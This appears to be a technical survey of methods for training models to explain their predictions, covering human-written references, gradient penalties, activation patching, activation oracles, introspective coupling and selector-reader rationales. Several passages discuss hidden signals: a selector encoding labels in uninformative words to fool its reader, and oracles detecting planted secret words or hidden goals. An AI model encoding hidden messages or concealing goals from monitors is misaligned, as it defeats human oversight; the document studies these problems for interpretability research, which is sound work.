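People can explain the same thing in many ways, so similar wording to a reference explanation is weak evidence that a model's explanation is correct. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using *e-SNLI* for evaluation instead manually compare the model's explanations with 50 to 100 randomly chosen reference explanations. Samples of this size give only rough estimates. With 100 examples, a share of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

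Marking explanations by hand is too slow to repeat for every saved version of a model, which leaves two automatic measures, label accuracy and perplexity on held-out explanations. Do and colleagues first trained a joint model on photographs with $\alpha = 0.4$ and kept the version with the best label accuracy. Its accuracy, averaged over the three classes, was 73%, but only 20% of its explanations were relevant in a sample where it predicted the correct label. They then set $\alpha$ to zero, kept the version with the lowest perplexity and trained a separate model to predict the label from the explanation. The share of relevant explanations rose to 35%, while label accuracy fell to 69.40%.

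Do and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between explanations and accuracy. But like Camburu and colleagues, they changed the loss and the selection rule together, so either change could have produced the improvement. Label accuracy may also have dropped because the second system's reader does not receive the photograph.

The result also seems to conflict with the T5 experiments, in which training on labels helped the explanations, but the two teams measured different things. Do and colleagues judged whether an explanation gave a good reason for the correct label, while Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how well a reader could predict the label from it. An explanation can make the label predictable without giving a good reason for it. In one of Do and colleagues' examples, the explainer generated a sentence of the form "Just because … doesn't mean …", and the reader correctly output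 "neutral", although the sentence was irrelevant to the photograph.

A sensible procedure is to keep the label loss, set a minimum label accuracy, choose the version with the lowest perplexity among those that meet it, and then grade a sample of its explanations by hand. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### When explanations slow the learning of labels

In *e-QRAQ*, Rosenbaum, Gao and Klinger (2017) found that the effect on predictions can depend on what the explanation contains. They used short artificial stories with some names hidden. In one, Silvia and Maria are on the porch, an unnamed person goes from the porch to the boudoir, and the question is where Maria is. The network can answer or ask who a hidden person is. It also has to output an explanation, which is either the possible answers (porch or boudoir) or the hidden names that would help settle the question.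 A simulator supplied the correct explanations, so no person had to write any.

Training the network to list possible answers left its predictions as good as before, and these explanations reached an F-score of 0.9. (The F-score combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of right items that are listed, and its maximum is 1.) Training it to list the relevant hidden names slowed its learning of predictions by a factor of about four, and those explanations reached only 0.09. The network was also bad at choosing which name to ask about, with an accuracy of about 0.5, though its accuracy at answering was over 0.9. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that explanations slow learning when the network already struggles with the prediction being explained. They added the prediction and explanation losses without weighting them, so a smaller weight on the harder explanation might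 have avoided the slowdown.

Hind and colleagues found small gains in accuracy with *TED*. They labelled 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons, such as "Win" or "Block". Adding the reasons raised accuracy on the moves from 96.5% to 97.4%, and the network gave both the correct move and the correct reason 96.3% of the time. On a loan dataset, accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.6%.

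In both tests, however, the explanations were generated by rules. The two loan rules agreed with only 72% of the real outcomes, so Hind and colleagues changed the other labels to match the rules. This made the task much easier than predicting who repays a loan, and they acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) extends the method from predicting combined classes to predicting labels and explanations separately, using shared features.

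### Training on highlighted evidence

People can also mark which parts of an input should or should not matter. Developers can compare these marks with an explanation computed from the classifier, such as its *input gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training with a loss on the gradient changes the classifier's own behaviour, whereas training on written explanations may change only the part of the model that writes them.

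Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient wherever an annotator has marked the input as irrelevant. For one example, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{d}\left(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_{k}\log p(k \mid x)\right)^2,$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here $x_d$ is one pixel or other input value, $k$ runs over the labels, and $A_d$ is 1 where the annotator marked the input as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. On a chest X-ray, $A_d$ would be 1 over the hospital's marker.

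They tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding a grey square in one corner whose shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly and 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy was about 96%, the same as the network achieved on ordinary digits.

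The annotations need not cover the whole dataset. In a simpler test with two equally good rules, the network always learned the same one until Ross and colleagues marked that rule's pixels as irrelevant. Changing this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch contained marked images, 50 were enough.

Validation accuracy can mislead developers when they choose $\lambda$, because the validation images may contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the label loss and the penalty are about equal. In their tests, a value of $\lambda$ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the network did no better than guessing.

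The method can remove only shortcuts that someone can mark. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray could alone reveal which hospital it came from, so masking the marker would leave many other clues. A gradient also describes only small changes to the input. It can be close to zero when the classifier is very confident, even if removing the marker entirely would change the predicted label.

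### Letting users correct an explanation

Users can correct explanations as they appear instead of marking examples in advance. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) presents a method for this called CAIPI. At each step, the system chooses an unlabelled example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the input mattered most. It finds these parts with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user points out the parts that should not have mattered.

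CAIPI then makes several copies of the example, changes an irrelevant part in each and keeps the label. It adds the copies to the training data. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, two such copies that lie exactly on the margin must receive the same score, so

$$\langle w, \delta - \delta' \rangle = 0,$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the changes made to the two copies. With enough different changes, the weight on the irrelevant part has to be close to zero.

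A developer can turn a user's correction to an explanation into new labelled examples, which are copies of the original with the irrelevant part changed. The classifier then learns from the correction only through a prediction loss on these copies. On a dataset of clothing images, a network trained without corrections was right on 97.8% of the training images and 48.2% of the test images. Test accuracy rose to 82.1% with one altered copy per correction and 85.8% with five. The gradient penalty, which scores the explanation directly, reached 85.3%, so the two ways of using a correction can be about equally useful. The copies also work for classifiers without usable gradients, but someone has to know how to change the irrelevant part without changing the correct label.

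### Do gains come from agreeing with people?

Training on human highlights may raise accuracy for reasons other than teaching the model to use the parts of the input that people use. When Shrestha and colleagues used random highlights to train models that answer questions about images, accuracy improved about as much as it had with human highlights. This suggested that the methods worked by reducing overfitting.

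Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, tested a stronger method against the same objection. Besides using the usual label loss, the method trains the model to answer correctly from the highlighted regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only the other regions, to give those other regions little importance, and to match the highlights overall. The table gives accuracy on test questions whose answers were distributed differently from those in training.

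| Dataset | Source of highlights | Labels only | Real highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | exact object masks | 36.80% | 43.78% | 33.28% |
| GQA | objects named in the program behind each question | 31.80% | 34.88% | 29.93% |
| VQA-HAT | people uncovering parts of a blurred image | 28.76% | 31.21% | 27.51% |

Random highlights reduced accuracy on all three datasets, so the gains depended on what the highlights contained. The gains were smallest on VQA-HAT, the only dataset where people made the highlights.

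Models whose importance scores agreed more with the highlights were not reliably more accurate. On CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between importance scores and highlights was 0.29 for the model trained on labels alone and 0.23 for the full method, which was the most accurate. Across many models, accuracy and average agreement were only weakly correlated (0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.19).

Ying and colleagues then divided 4 million individual predictions by how faithful the importance scores were. They judged faithfulness by whether removing the supposedly important regions changed the model's confidence and whether keeping only those regions preserved it. When the scores were faithful, a prediction was correct about 90% of the time if they agreed closely with the highlights and about 12.5% of the time if they agreed least. When the scores were unfaithful, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy.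 These are correlations, but they suggest that developers should check faithfulness before treating agreement with people as a sign of good reasoning.

### An expert who grades both outputs

Writing or marking explanations takes time, and an expert may find it easier to grade them. *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (Behrens, Teso and Mottin, 2021) describes Explearn, a system that learns from such grades. At step $t$ it receives an input $x_t$, such as a patient's record, and outputs an explanation $z_t$ and a label $y_t$. The expert returns one grade between 0 and 1 that covers both.

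Explearn estimates the grade for every possible pair from its similarity to pairs that the expert has already graded. It chooses the pair that maximises

$$\mu_t(x_t, z, y) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(x_t, z, y),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the estimated grade, $\sigma_t$ is the uncertainty of the estimate and $\beta_t$ controls how much the system explores. It therefore sometimes tries a pair because it knows little about it.

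*Regret* is the difference between the best possible grade and the grade of the chosen pair. With high probability, the method's total regret after $T$ steps is guaranteed to grow no faster than $\sqrt{T\gamma_T\beta_T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma_T$ depends on how the system measures similarity. If $\gamma_T$ grows slowly enough, the average regret per step approaches zero.

This may take far more cases than any expert would grade. The theorem uses $\beta_t = 2\omega^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$, where $\omega$ limits how complicated the expert's grading can be and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Even with $\gamma_T = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression in the guarantee is about 17,000 after 1,000 steps, although total regret could not exceed 1,000 by then. Behrens and colleagues report encouraging initial experiments, but the theorem guarantees little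 about the early stages of learning.

The guarantee also covers only the expert's grades. A physician might give a high grade to "fever and dry cough" as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia, even if the system chose the diagnosis because the patient's record resembled earlier ones that had received high grades. The explanation would be plausible but would not describe how the system reached its choice.

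### Testing whether labels and explanations are connected

The same objection applies to every model trained to imitate explanations written by people. Narang and colleagues, who developed the joint T5 model, acknowledged that it could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. A large network might learn to predict labels and imitate explanations equally well without using the same information for both.

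Wiegreffe and colleagues responded with two tests. In the first, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's representation of the input words. If labels and explanations are connected, they should fail at about the same noise level. On the three-choice CoS-E questions, both stayed stable up to a noise variance of 15 and broke down at 20. The other datasets gave similar results.

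The second test compared which input words mattered for the label and which mattered for the explanation. The team used gradients to find the words that most affected the explanation, removed the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model. Label accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of random words. Removing the words that most affected the label also damaged the explanations more than random removal did.

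Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is especially weak, because enough noise will ruin any two outputs that depend on the same input. At a noise variance of 20, the model produced sentences such as "a hamburger is a hamburger".

The second test could detect an X-ray system whose label depends on the marker while its explanation depends on the lungs. But two separate networks could pass it on *e-SNLI*, because the words that determine the correct label are usually the ones people mention when explaining it. Passing the tests therefore counters the claim that labels and explanations have nothing in common, but not the claim that the explanation leaves out what decided the label.

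The early experiments used small recurrent networks, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well current language models explain. The objection to the references applies to models of any size, and Rio-Torto and colleagues still raised it in 2026 against training on radiologists' sentences. In the same year, Mayne and colleagues found that current models' explanations help observers predict the models' behaviour. However, they tested finished models, so their results can't show how much training on human-written reasons contributed.

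## Training on explanations measured from the model itself

Developers can run an experiment on the model, such as covering the marker on a chest X-ray, and use the result as the reference explanation instead of asking people for reasons. A program can run thousands of these experiments and write each result as a standard sentence, such as "The output would change to B". The explainer then trains on these sentences with the usual explanation loss, so this method still optimises explanations directly.

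### What each measurement can establish

*Input ablation* removes part of the input and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the output depended on that part, at least for this input and this way of removing it. If the output stays the same, the part may still matter. A sentiment classifier might still label "The food was terrible and the service was awful" as negative with either adjective removed, so removing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. A label can also stay the same while the model's confidence drops from 95% to 55%.

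*Activation patching* changes the network's internal state instead. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", copies an activation from the Rome run into the Paris run, and checks whether the answer changes from France to Italy. If it does, the activation at that layer and position can affect the answer. But the result depends on the second input. For "Paris is a city in", an activation copied from "Rome" might change the answer, while one copied from "Lyon" probably wouldn't. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, so a patch that has no effect is only weak evidence that the activation doesn't matter.

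A *feature label* describes a direction in the space of a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large set. Researchers call these directions *features* and hope each one corresponds to something recognisable, such as the names of cities. To label a feature, a program collects the passages that activate it most, and a language model summarises what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels.

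These labels are weaker evidence than ablation or patching because they describe the text that activates a feature, not how the feature affects the output. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites other work showing that labels can also be too broad, get the meaning wrong or fail to distinguish one feature from another.

### Learning to predict the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers on all three kinds of reference in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They left the model under study (the *target*) unchanged and trained a separate model as the explainer, which could start as a copy of the target.

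For feature labels, the explainer had to describe what kind of input activates a given feature. The team inserted the feature's direction into the explainer's input, where a word's embedding would normally go, and used the Neuronpedia label as the reference. The SAEs had about 131,000 features for each layer of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, and the team held out 50 per layer for testing.

For patching, the explainer had to predict whether a patch would change the target's answer to a factual question and, if so, what the new answer would be. The training data for Llama-3.1-8B contained about 13,500 examples, and the patch changed the answer in roughly half of them.

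The ablation experiment used multiple-choice exam questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Each target had 12,642 training examples and 1,395 test examples.

The table gives the main scores. For features, a language model graded how similar each description was to the Neuronpedia label, on a scale that goes up to 100 in this table. For patching and hints, the score is the percentage of cases where the explainer was right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

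| Question | Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained model from another family | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hints | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer in about two-thirds of the examples, but without training the model predicted a change in only 8.6%. Training on around 12,600 measured references was enough to correct most of this underreporting.

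The patching scores are less impressive than they look. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen explainer without showing it the patched activation, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so it could guess most outcomes from the question and the location of the patch. In the Llama data, for instance, the prompt listed the possible answers, and a patch at the word for the second input's answer ("Italy" in the example above) always changed the output. An explainer can learn this rule without learning anything about the activation.

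### Training on labels that contain mistakes

Feature labels are often wrong, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the explainer failed. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the lowest possible grade. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to poor Neuronpedia labels, 11% to the grader, and 18% to features that are active too rarely to characterise. Only about 27% were plain mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described phrases that express a contrast, but the official label mentioned technical terms related to computation.

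The explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels on one test. A language model, the *simulator*, read a description and predicted where in a text the feature would be active. Its predictions had a correlation with the feature's real activity of 0.451 when it used the trained Llama explainer's descriptions and 0.433 when it used the Neuronpedia labels. The explainer may have scored higher because it didn't learn the labels' irregular mistakes, but it would still learn a systematic one, such as never mentioning a feature's effect on the output.

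Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter out bad labels before training. It checked whether the passages that activate a feature share a clear pattern, and whether the label is specific and supported by those passages. They then trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters to generate the label from the feature's direction alone. They added the direction to the model's activations at one layer and trained only the later layers, so that the direction's meaning stayed fixed.

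The score was the percentage of descriptions that a grader judged to agree with the Neuronpedia label. On held-out features that had passed the same filter, the 27B model scored 1.6% without training, 36.4% after training on 1,500 labels and 52.3% after training on 48,000, so 1,500 labels were enough for most of the improvement. With 12,000 labels, scores ranged from 48.1% for an early layer of the 27B model to 3.9% for a late layer of the 1B model.

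The 27B explainer also worked, without further training, on a second SAE with different features for the same layer, scoring 64.4%. However, the test features all had clear labels, so these scores are weak evidence about features that failed the filter. An explanation that disagreed with the label was also not always wrong. For example, one feature was consistently most active on the word "forever". Its label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the explainer's output was "forever".

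### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

In every row of the earlier table, the trained copy of the target scored higher than a trained model from another family. Li and colleagues interpret this as *privileged access*, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. The copy also needed less data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final grade on held-out features, while the Qwen explainer reached 35% of its final grade.

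A simpler interpretation is that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's. An older Llama model of the same size and an instruction-tuned version of the target scored 77.0 and 77.1 on the target's features, about the same as the copy. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and the copy scored 43.5.

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B needed a linear map to convert the target's activations into its own format. It scored 63.9 when the map started with random values and 74.1 when Li and colleagues had first trained the map to align the two models' activations. They conclude that similar activations predict good explanations.

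The Gemma 3 experiments also suggest that a larger model can overcome the disadvantage of explaining another model's features. Meng and colleagues mapped features of the 1B model into the 27B explainer, which had never trained on labels for them. It scored 18.2%, against 17.6% for the 1B model's own explainer. The 4B model's own explainer still did better than the 27B explainer, at 37.6% against 32.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 27B explainer had trained on twice as many labels.

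For hints, a copy has a more obvious advantage. It starts with the target's weights, so it can work out what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas a model from another family has to learn from examples how the target tends to answer. A copy of the target is a sensible starting point for a developer, whether or not its advantage counts as introspection.

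### One-word explanations and how far they transfer

Researchers can also use measured references to train a model to explain its own labels in words. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. The models classified the sentiment of short texts, the topic of news articles, and the relation between two sentences.

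To find the most important word in an input $x$, they replaced each word $w$ in turn with "[REDACTED]" and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w}).$$

They used the word with the largest drop to make references in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the *attribution* is "hate" and the *redaction* is "I [REDACTED] waking up early". The *counterfactual* is "I love waking up early", with a replacement word from the model itself that fits its second most likely label.

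An explanation counted as faithful if editing the input as the explanation suggested changed the model's label. Most of the references failed this test. On sentiment, only 34.2% of the 7B model's attribution references passed, because removing the most important word often isn't enough to change the label. Doi and colleagues therefore call the references "pseudo-faithful". The references still did much better than the model's original explanations, 12.4% of which passed.

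Training used 50,000 of these references, plus 10,000 ordinary instruction examples so that the model would keep its other skills. The table shows the share of faithful explanations on new sentiment examples.

| Model | Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | attribution | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| Tulu-2 7B | redaction | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| Tulu-2 7B | counterfactual | 17.3% | 24.1% |
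| Tulu-2 13B | attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Tulu-2 13B | redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Tulu-2 13B | counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Across all tasks, styles and model sizes, faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on the correct labels alone changed it little or lowered it, so the references seem to have caused the improvement. After training, the 7B model's attribution score was close to that of its references. Better references might therefore help more than further training on the same ones.

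Some of the improvement carried over to explanations the models had not trained on. When the prompt allowed any number of words, the share of faithful attributions on sentiment rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Listing more words can raise this score, because removing more of the input is more likely to change the label. The 7B model's counterfactuals didn't improve in this setting (24.6% before training and 23.1% after).

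Doi and colleagues also report transfer between styles. A model that had learned to name important words became better at deleting or replacing them. For one style, they found signs of transfer to tasks outside the training data. But all three styles rely on finding a word that affects the label, so the results don't show that the model would be more faithful about reasons that nobody can test by editing a word.

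### Questions that nobody can measure

A developer who can measure an answer doesn't strictly need an explainer to predict it, although the explainer may take less compute. An explainer is most useful where no measurement exists, but those cases have no reference answers, so its answers depend on how well it generalises from cases that somebody could check.

The feature experiments included a mild test of this. Li and colleagues applied explainers trained on SAE features to ordinary activations, which have no published labels, and scored the descriptions with the simulator. The trained Llama explainer reached a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.43 for Llama without this training. But the trained Qwen explainer reached only 0.21, although it had done fairly well on SAE features. An explainer that scores well on the kind of case it was trained on therefore may not score well on another kind.

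*Activation oracles* depend much more heavily on generalisation. They are language models that receive another model's activations and a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples with answers already known from the context. For example, when the researchers had told the target model to act like a pirate, they knew the right answer to a question about its persona. Other training questions covered whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations.

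These references guarantee only that an answer is true of the text, not that the target used the information. An oracle might reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer the question from that reconstruction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this *text inversion* and describes it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on facts that were missing from the text. They fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% for an oracle without training. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Reconstructing the text can't explain these correct answers, but most answers were wrong.

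In another test, each target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had no secret word.

Variety in the training data seems to help with such cases. In one comparison, most test scores improved when the team kept the total at 400,000 examples but used 60% of them for predicting neighbouring words, which left fewer questions with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also predicts that the largest future gains will come from better versions of this kind of task, which needs no human labels.

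Researchers could score these tests only because they or others had planted the secrets. If a model developed a hidden goal by itself, they would have no known answer to score against. The oracles' confidence would be little help, because they often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty. Natural language autoencoders can be trained without known answers, because the training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

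### When the references describe an older version of the model

A measured reference describes the model at the time of the experiment. If developers train that model to explain itself, its behaviour may change during training and make the references *stale*. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it. The reference for removing the hint is then "The output would change to B". After training, the model might answer B in both cases, so it would be wrong to repeat the reference. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training the explainer to explain the original, unchanged model, but the trained explainer is then strictly a different model from the one it explains.

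Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens when the references stay fixed. They measured the behaviour of Qwen3-8B before training, then trained it on the resulting explanations while discouraging changes in its behaviour. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p$ the model in training, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(e^{*} \mid q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\right].$$

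The first term scores the explanations. The second penalises answers that differ from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

They used three tasks. The first was the exam questions with hints. The second asked for moral judgements of people in Reddit posts, which can depend on whether the model believes the user is the person in the story. The third was about whether the model refuses a request when the user claims a role, such as kindergarten teacher.

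Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour changed somewhat, and its explanations changed with it. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. On the exam questions, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour in about 88% of cases and its original behaviour in 78.5%, although every reference explanation used in training described the original behaviour. Where the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for the exam questions, 82% for the moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

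A fresh copy of the original Qwen trained on explanations of the new behaviour matched only 78.5% of them, so the new behaviour was not simply easier to explain.

This is surprising because the loss favours the original behaviour wherever the two differ. The explainer can match most of the references either by learning what the original model would have done or by working out what it would do itself. Guo and colleagues suggest that training reuses the computation that produces the answer, which would favour the second strategy. To test this, they patched activations at many locations and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty.

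Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the coupling disappeared. The model's answers matched the original ones in only about 54% of training cases, compared with 86% with the penalty, and its explanations fitted the original behaviour better than its own. The coupling appeared with even a very small penalty, at $\lambda$ of about 0.005 or more.

Coupling seems to depend on how well the references fit the model's current behaviour during training. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues generated new references at every step and deliberately made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the old and the new behaviour.

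That threshold may not apply elsewhere. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on references measured from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's own only 53% of the time. The explanations' accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than they matched Llama's. Wrong references that come from another model's real behaviour may do less damage than random ones. The team also reports a test with different learning rates that contradicts their hypothesis, and they call their account incomplete.

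Explanations can reflect behaviour that developers add deliberately. While training on explanations of the exam questions, the model also learned answers to nonsense questions but was given no explanations for them. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time. A model trained on the exam explanations but not on the nonsense questions did no better than chance.

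The team also mixed in more realistic training data, including empathetic conversations that make models more likely to agree with users. In all four such tests, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour better than its original behaviour. Developers may therefore not have to repeat every measurement after each update, but they would still have to measure a sample on the updated model to check whether its explanations match its new behaviour.

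Each model in these experiments answered one standard question about one type of cue, so the experiments don't show that longer, free-text explanations would stay up to date. The method also needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever role the user claims, almost every reference explanation is the same sentence, stating that the refusal would not change, and the explainer can achieve a low loss by always repeating it.

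## Training through predictions made from selected features or named concepts

Optimising predictions requires inputs and labels but no reference explanations. In the oldest form of this approach, the explanation is a piece of the input. One network, the *selector*, picks a few words or pixels, and a second network, the *reader*, predicts the label from those alone. The developer trains both networks with a single loss on the predicted label.

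### Picking words from a beer review

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. The selector gives every word a probability and then samples a selection $z$, in which $z_t$ is 1 if it picks word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reader predicts the rating $\hat{y}$ from the picked words. For one rating, the cost is

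$$\text{cost}(z) = (\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The second term penalises every picked word. The third penalises every switch between picked and unpicked words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ and tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004. At 0.0003, a ten-word phrase in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 0.0042, while ten separate words add 0.015. These small weights matter because a reader that saw whole reviews had a mean squared error of only 0.0087.

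A word is either in the selection or out of it, so ordinary gradients cannot pass from the reader back to the selector. But the probability of each selection does change smoothly with the selector's parameters $\theta$, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\text{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)\right].$$

The selector samples a few selections for the same review, and each one gets a loss computed from the reader's error and the penalty. The update lowers the probability of high-loss selections more than that of low-loss ones. This is reinforcement learning with the negative loss as the reward. The selections were poor in the first few passes through the data and improved only after the selector had tried many alternatives.

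The test set had 994 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words selected to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A network that weighted words by attention scored 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

These results depended on careful selection of the training data. Beers that look good also tend to smell good, and the ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. When two ratings are strongly correlated, words about smell predict the appearance rating nearly as well as words about appearance do, so the label loss is nearly the same whichever the selector picks. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen because their ratings were less correlated.

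### Picking a fixed number of features

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to explain an existing classifier. In its method, L2X, the reader learns to predict the classifier's output instead of the correct label, and the user fixes the number of selected features, $k$, in advance. The aim is to maximise the information that the selected features carry about the output, and the training loss comes from the same kind of lower bound used for a text bottleneck.

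L2X avoids sampling whole selections by making the choice continuous during training. It gives each feature $i$ a probability $p_i$, adds random noise $G_i$ to the logarithm, and computes weights

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to a definite choice. Suppose two words have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.7. At $\tau = 1$ their weights are 0.57 and 0.43. At $\tau = 0.1$, the value used for L2X, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so they almost select one word but still change smoothly with the scores. L2X repeats the draw $k$ times, keeps each feature's largest weight and multiplies the input by these weights. After training, it selects the $k$ features with the highest scores.

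L2X picked ten words from each film review. The classifier gave its original label to over 90% of the reviews when all the other words were blanked out. On a sample of 500 reviews, people who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the full review. Neither the classifier nor these people had trained alongside the selector, so a private code between the selector and the model trained to predict from its chosen words would not have helped them.

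### How "the" and "a" can signal the label

The danger of such a code is greatest when the selection is very short. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive, and every review contains both "the" and "a". The selector sees the whole review and may pick one word. It could pick a word that expresses the writer's opinion, such as "superb" or "dull". Such words indicate the correct label only 90% of the time, because a positive review may describe a film as "never dull". Or the selector could work out the label itself, then pick "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative.

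| Selection | Loss with a co-trained reader | Loss with a reader trained on random words |
|---|---|---|
| the opinion word | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| "the" if positive, "a" if negative | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The co-trained reader learns that "the" means positive and "a" means negative, so it is always right even though the selected words explain nothing. Training favours this code here because no single opinion word is as reliable. A penalty on length makes this worse, since a faithful selection might need the two words "never dull" where the code needs one.

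A reader trained on randomly chosen words has seen "the" equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it can only guess the label from that word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes the corresponding point about L2X's theory, that the loss measures information as intended only if the reader's output equals the probability of the label given the selected values. A reader trained together with the selector can break this condition by also learning from which features the selector picked.

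### Training the reader on random subsets

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the problem is general. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, then the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selected chooses at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and encodes the label in its choice of feature.

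They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. L2X, limited to a single pixel per image, reached 96.0% accuracy with its own reader. The pixel was often part of the blank background.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the reader separately. For every training image, a program keeps each pixel with probability 1/2, independently of what the image shows, and the reader learns to predict the label from whatever remains. The selector then trains against this reader:

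$$\max_{\text{selector}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid x_s) - \lambda\,|s|\right],$$

where $x_s$ is the selected part of the input and $|s|$ is its size. The selector's choices never update the reader, so the two cannot agree on a code. The same kind of reader can also grade selections from any other method, and Jethani and colleagues call this test EVAL-X. The table gives accuracy on the digits.

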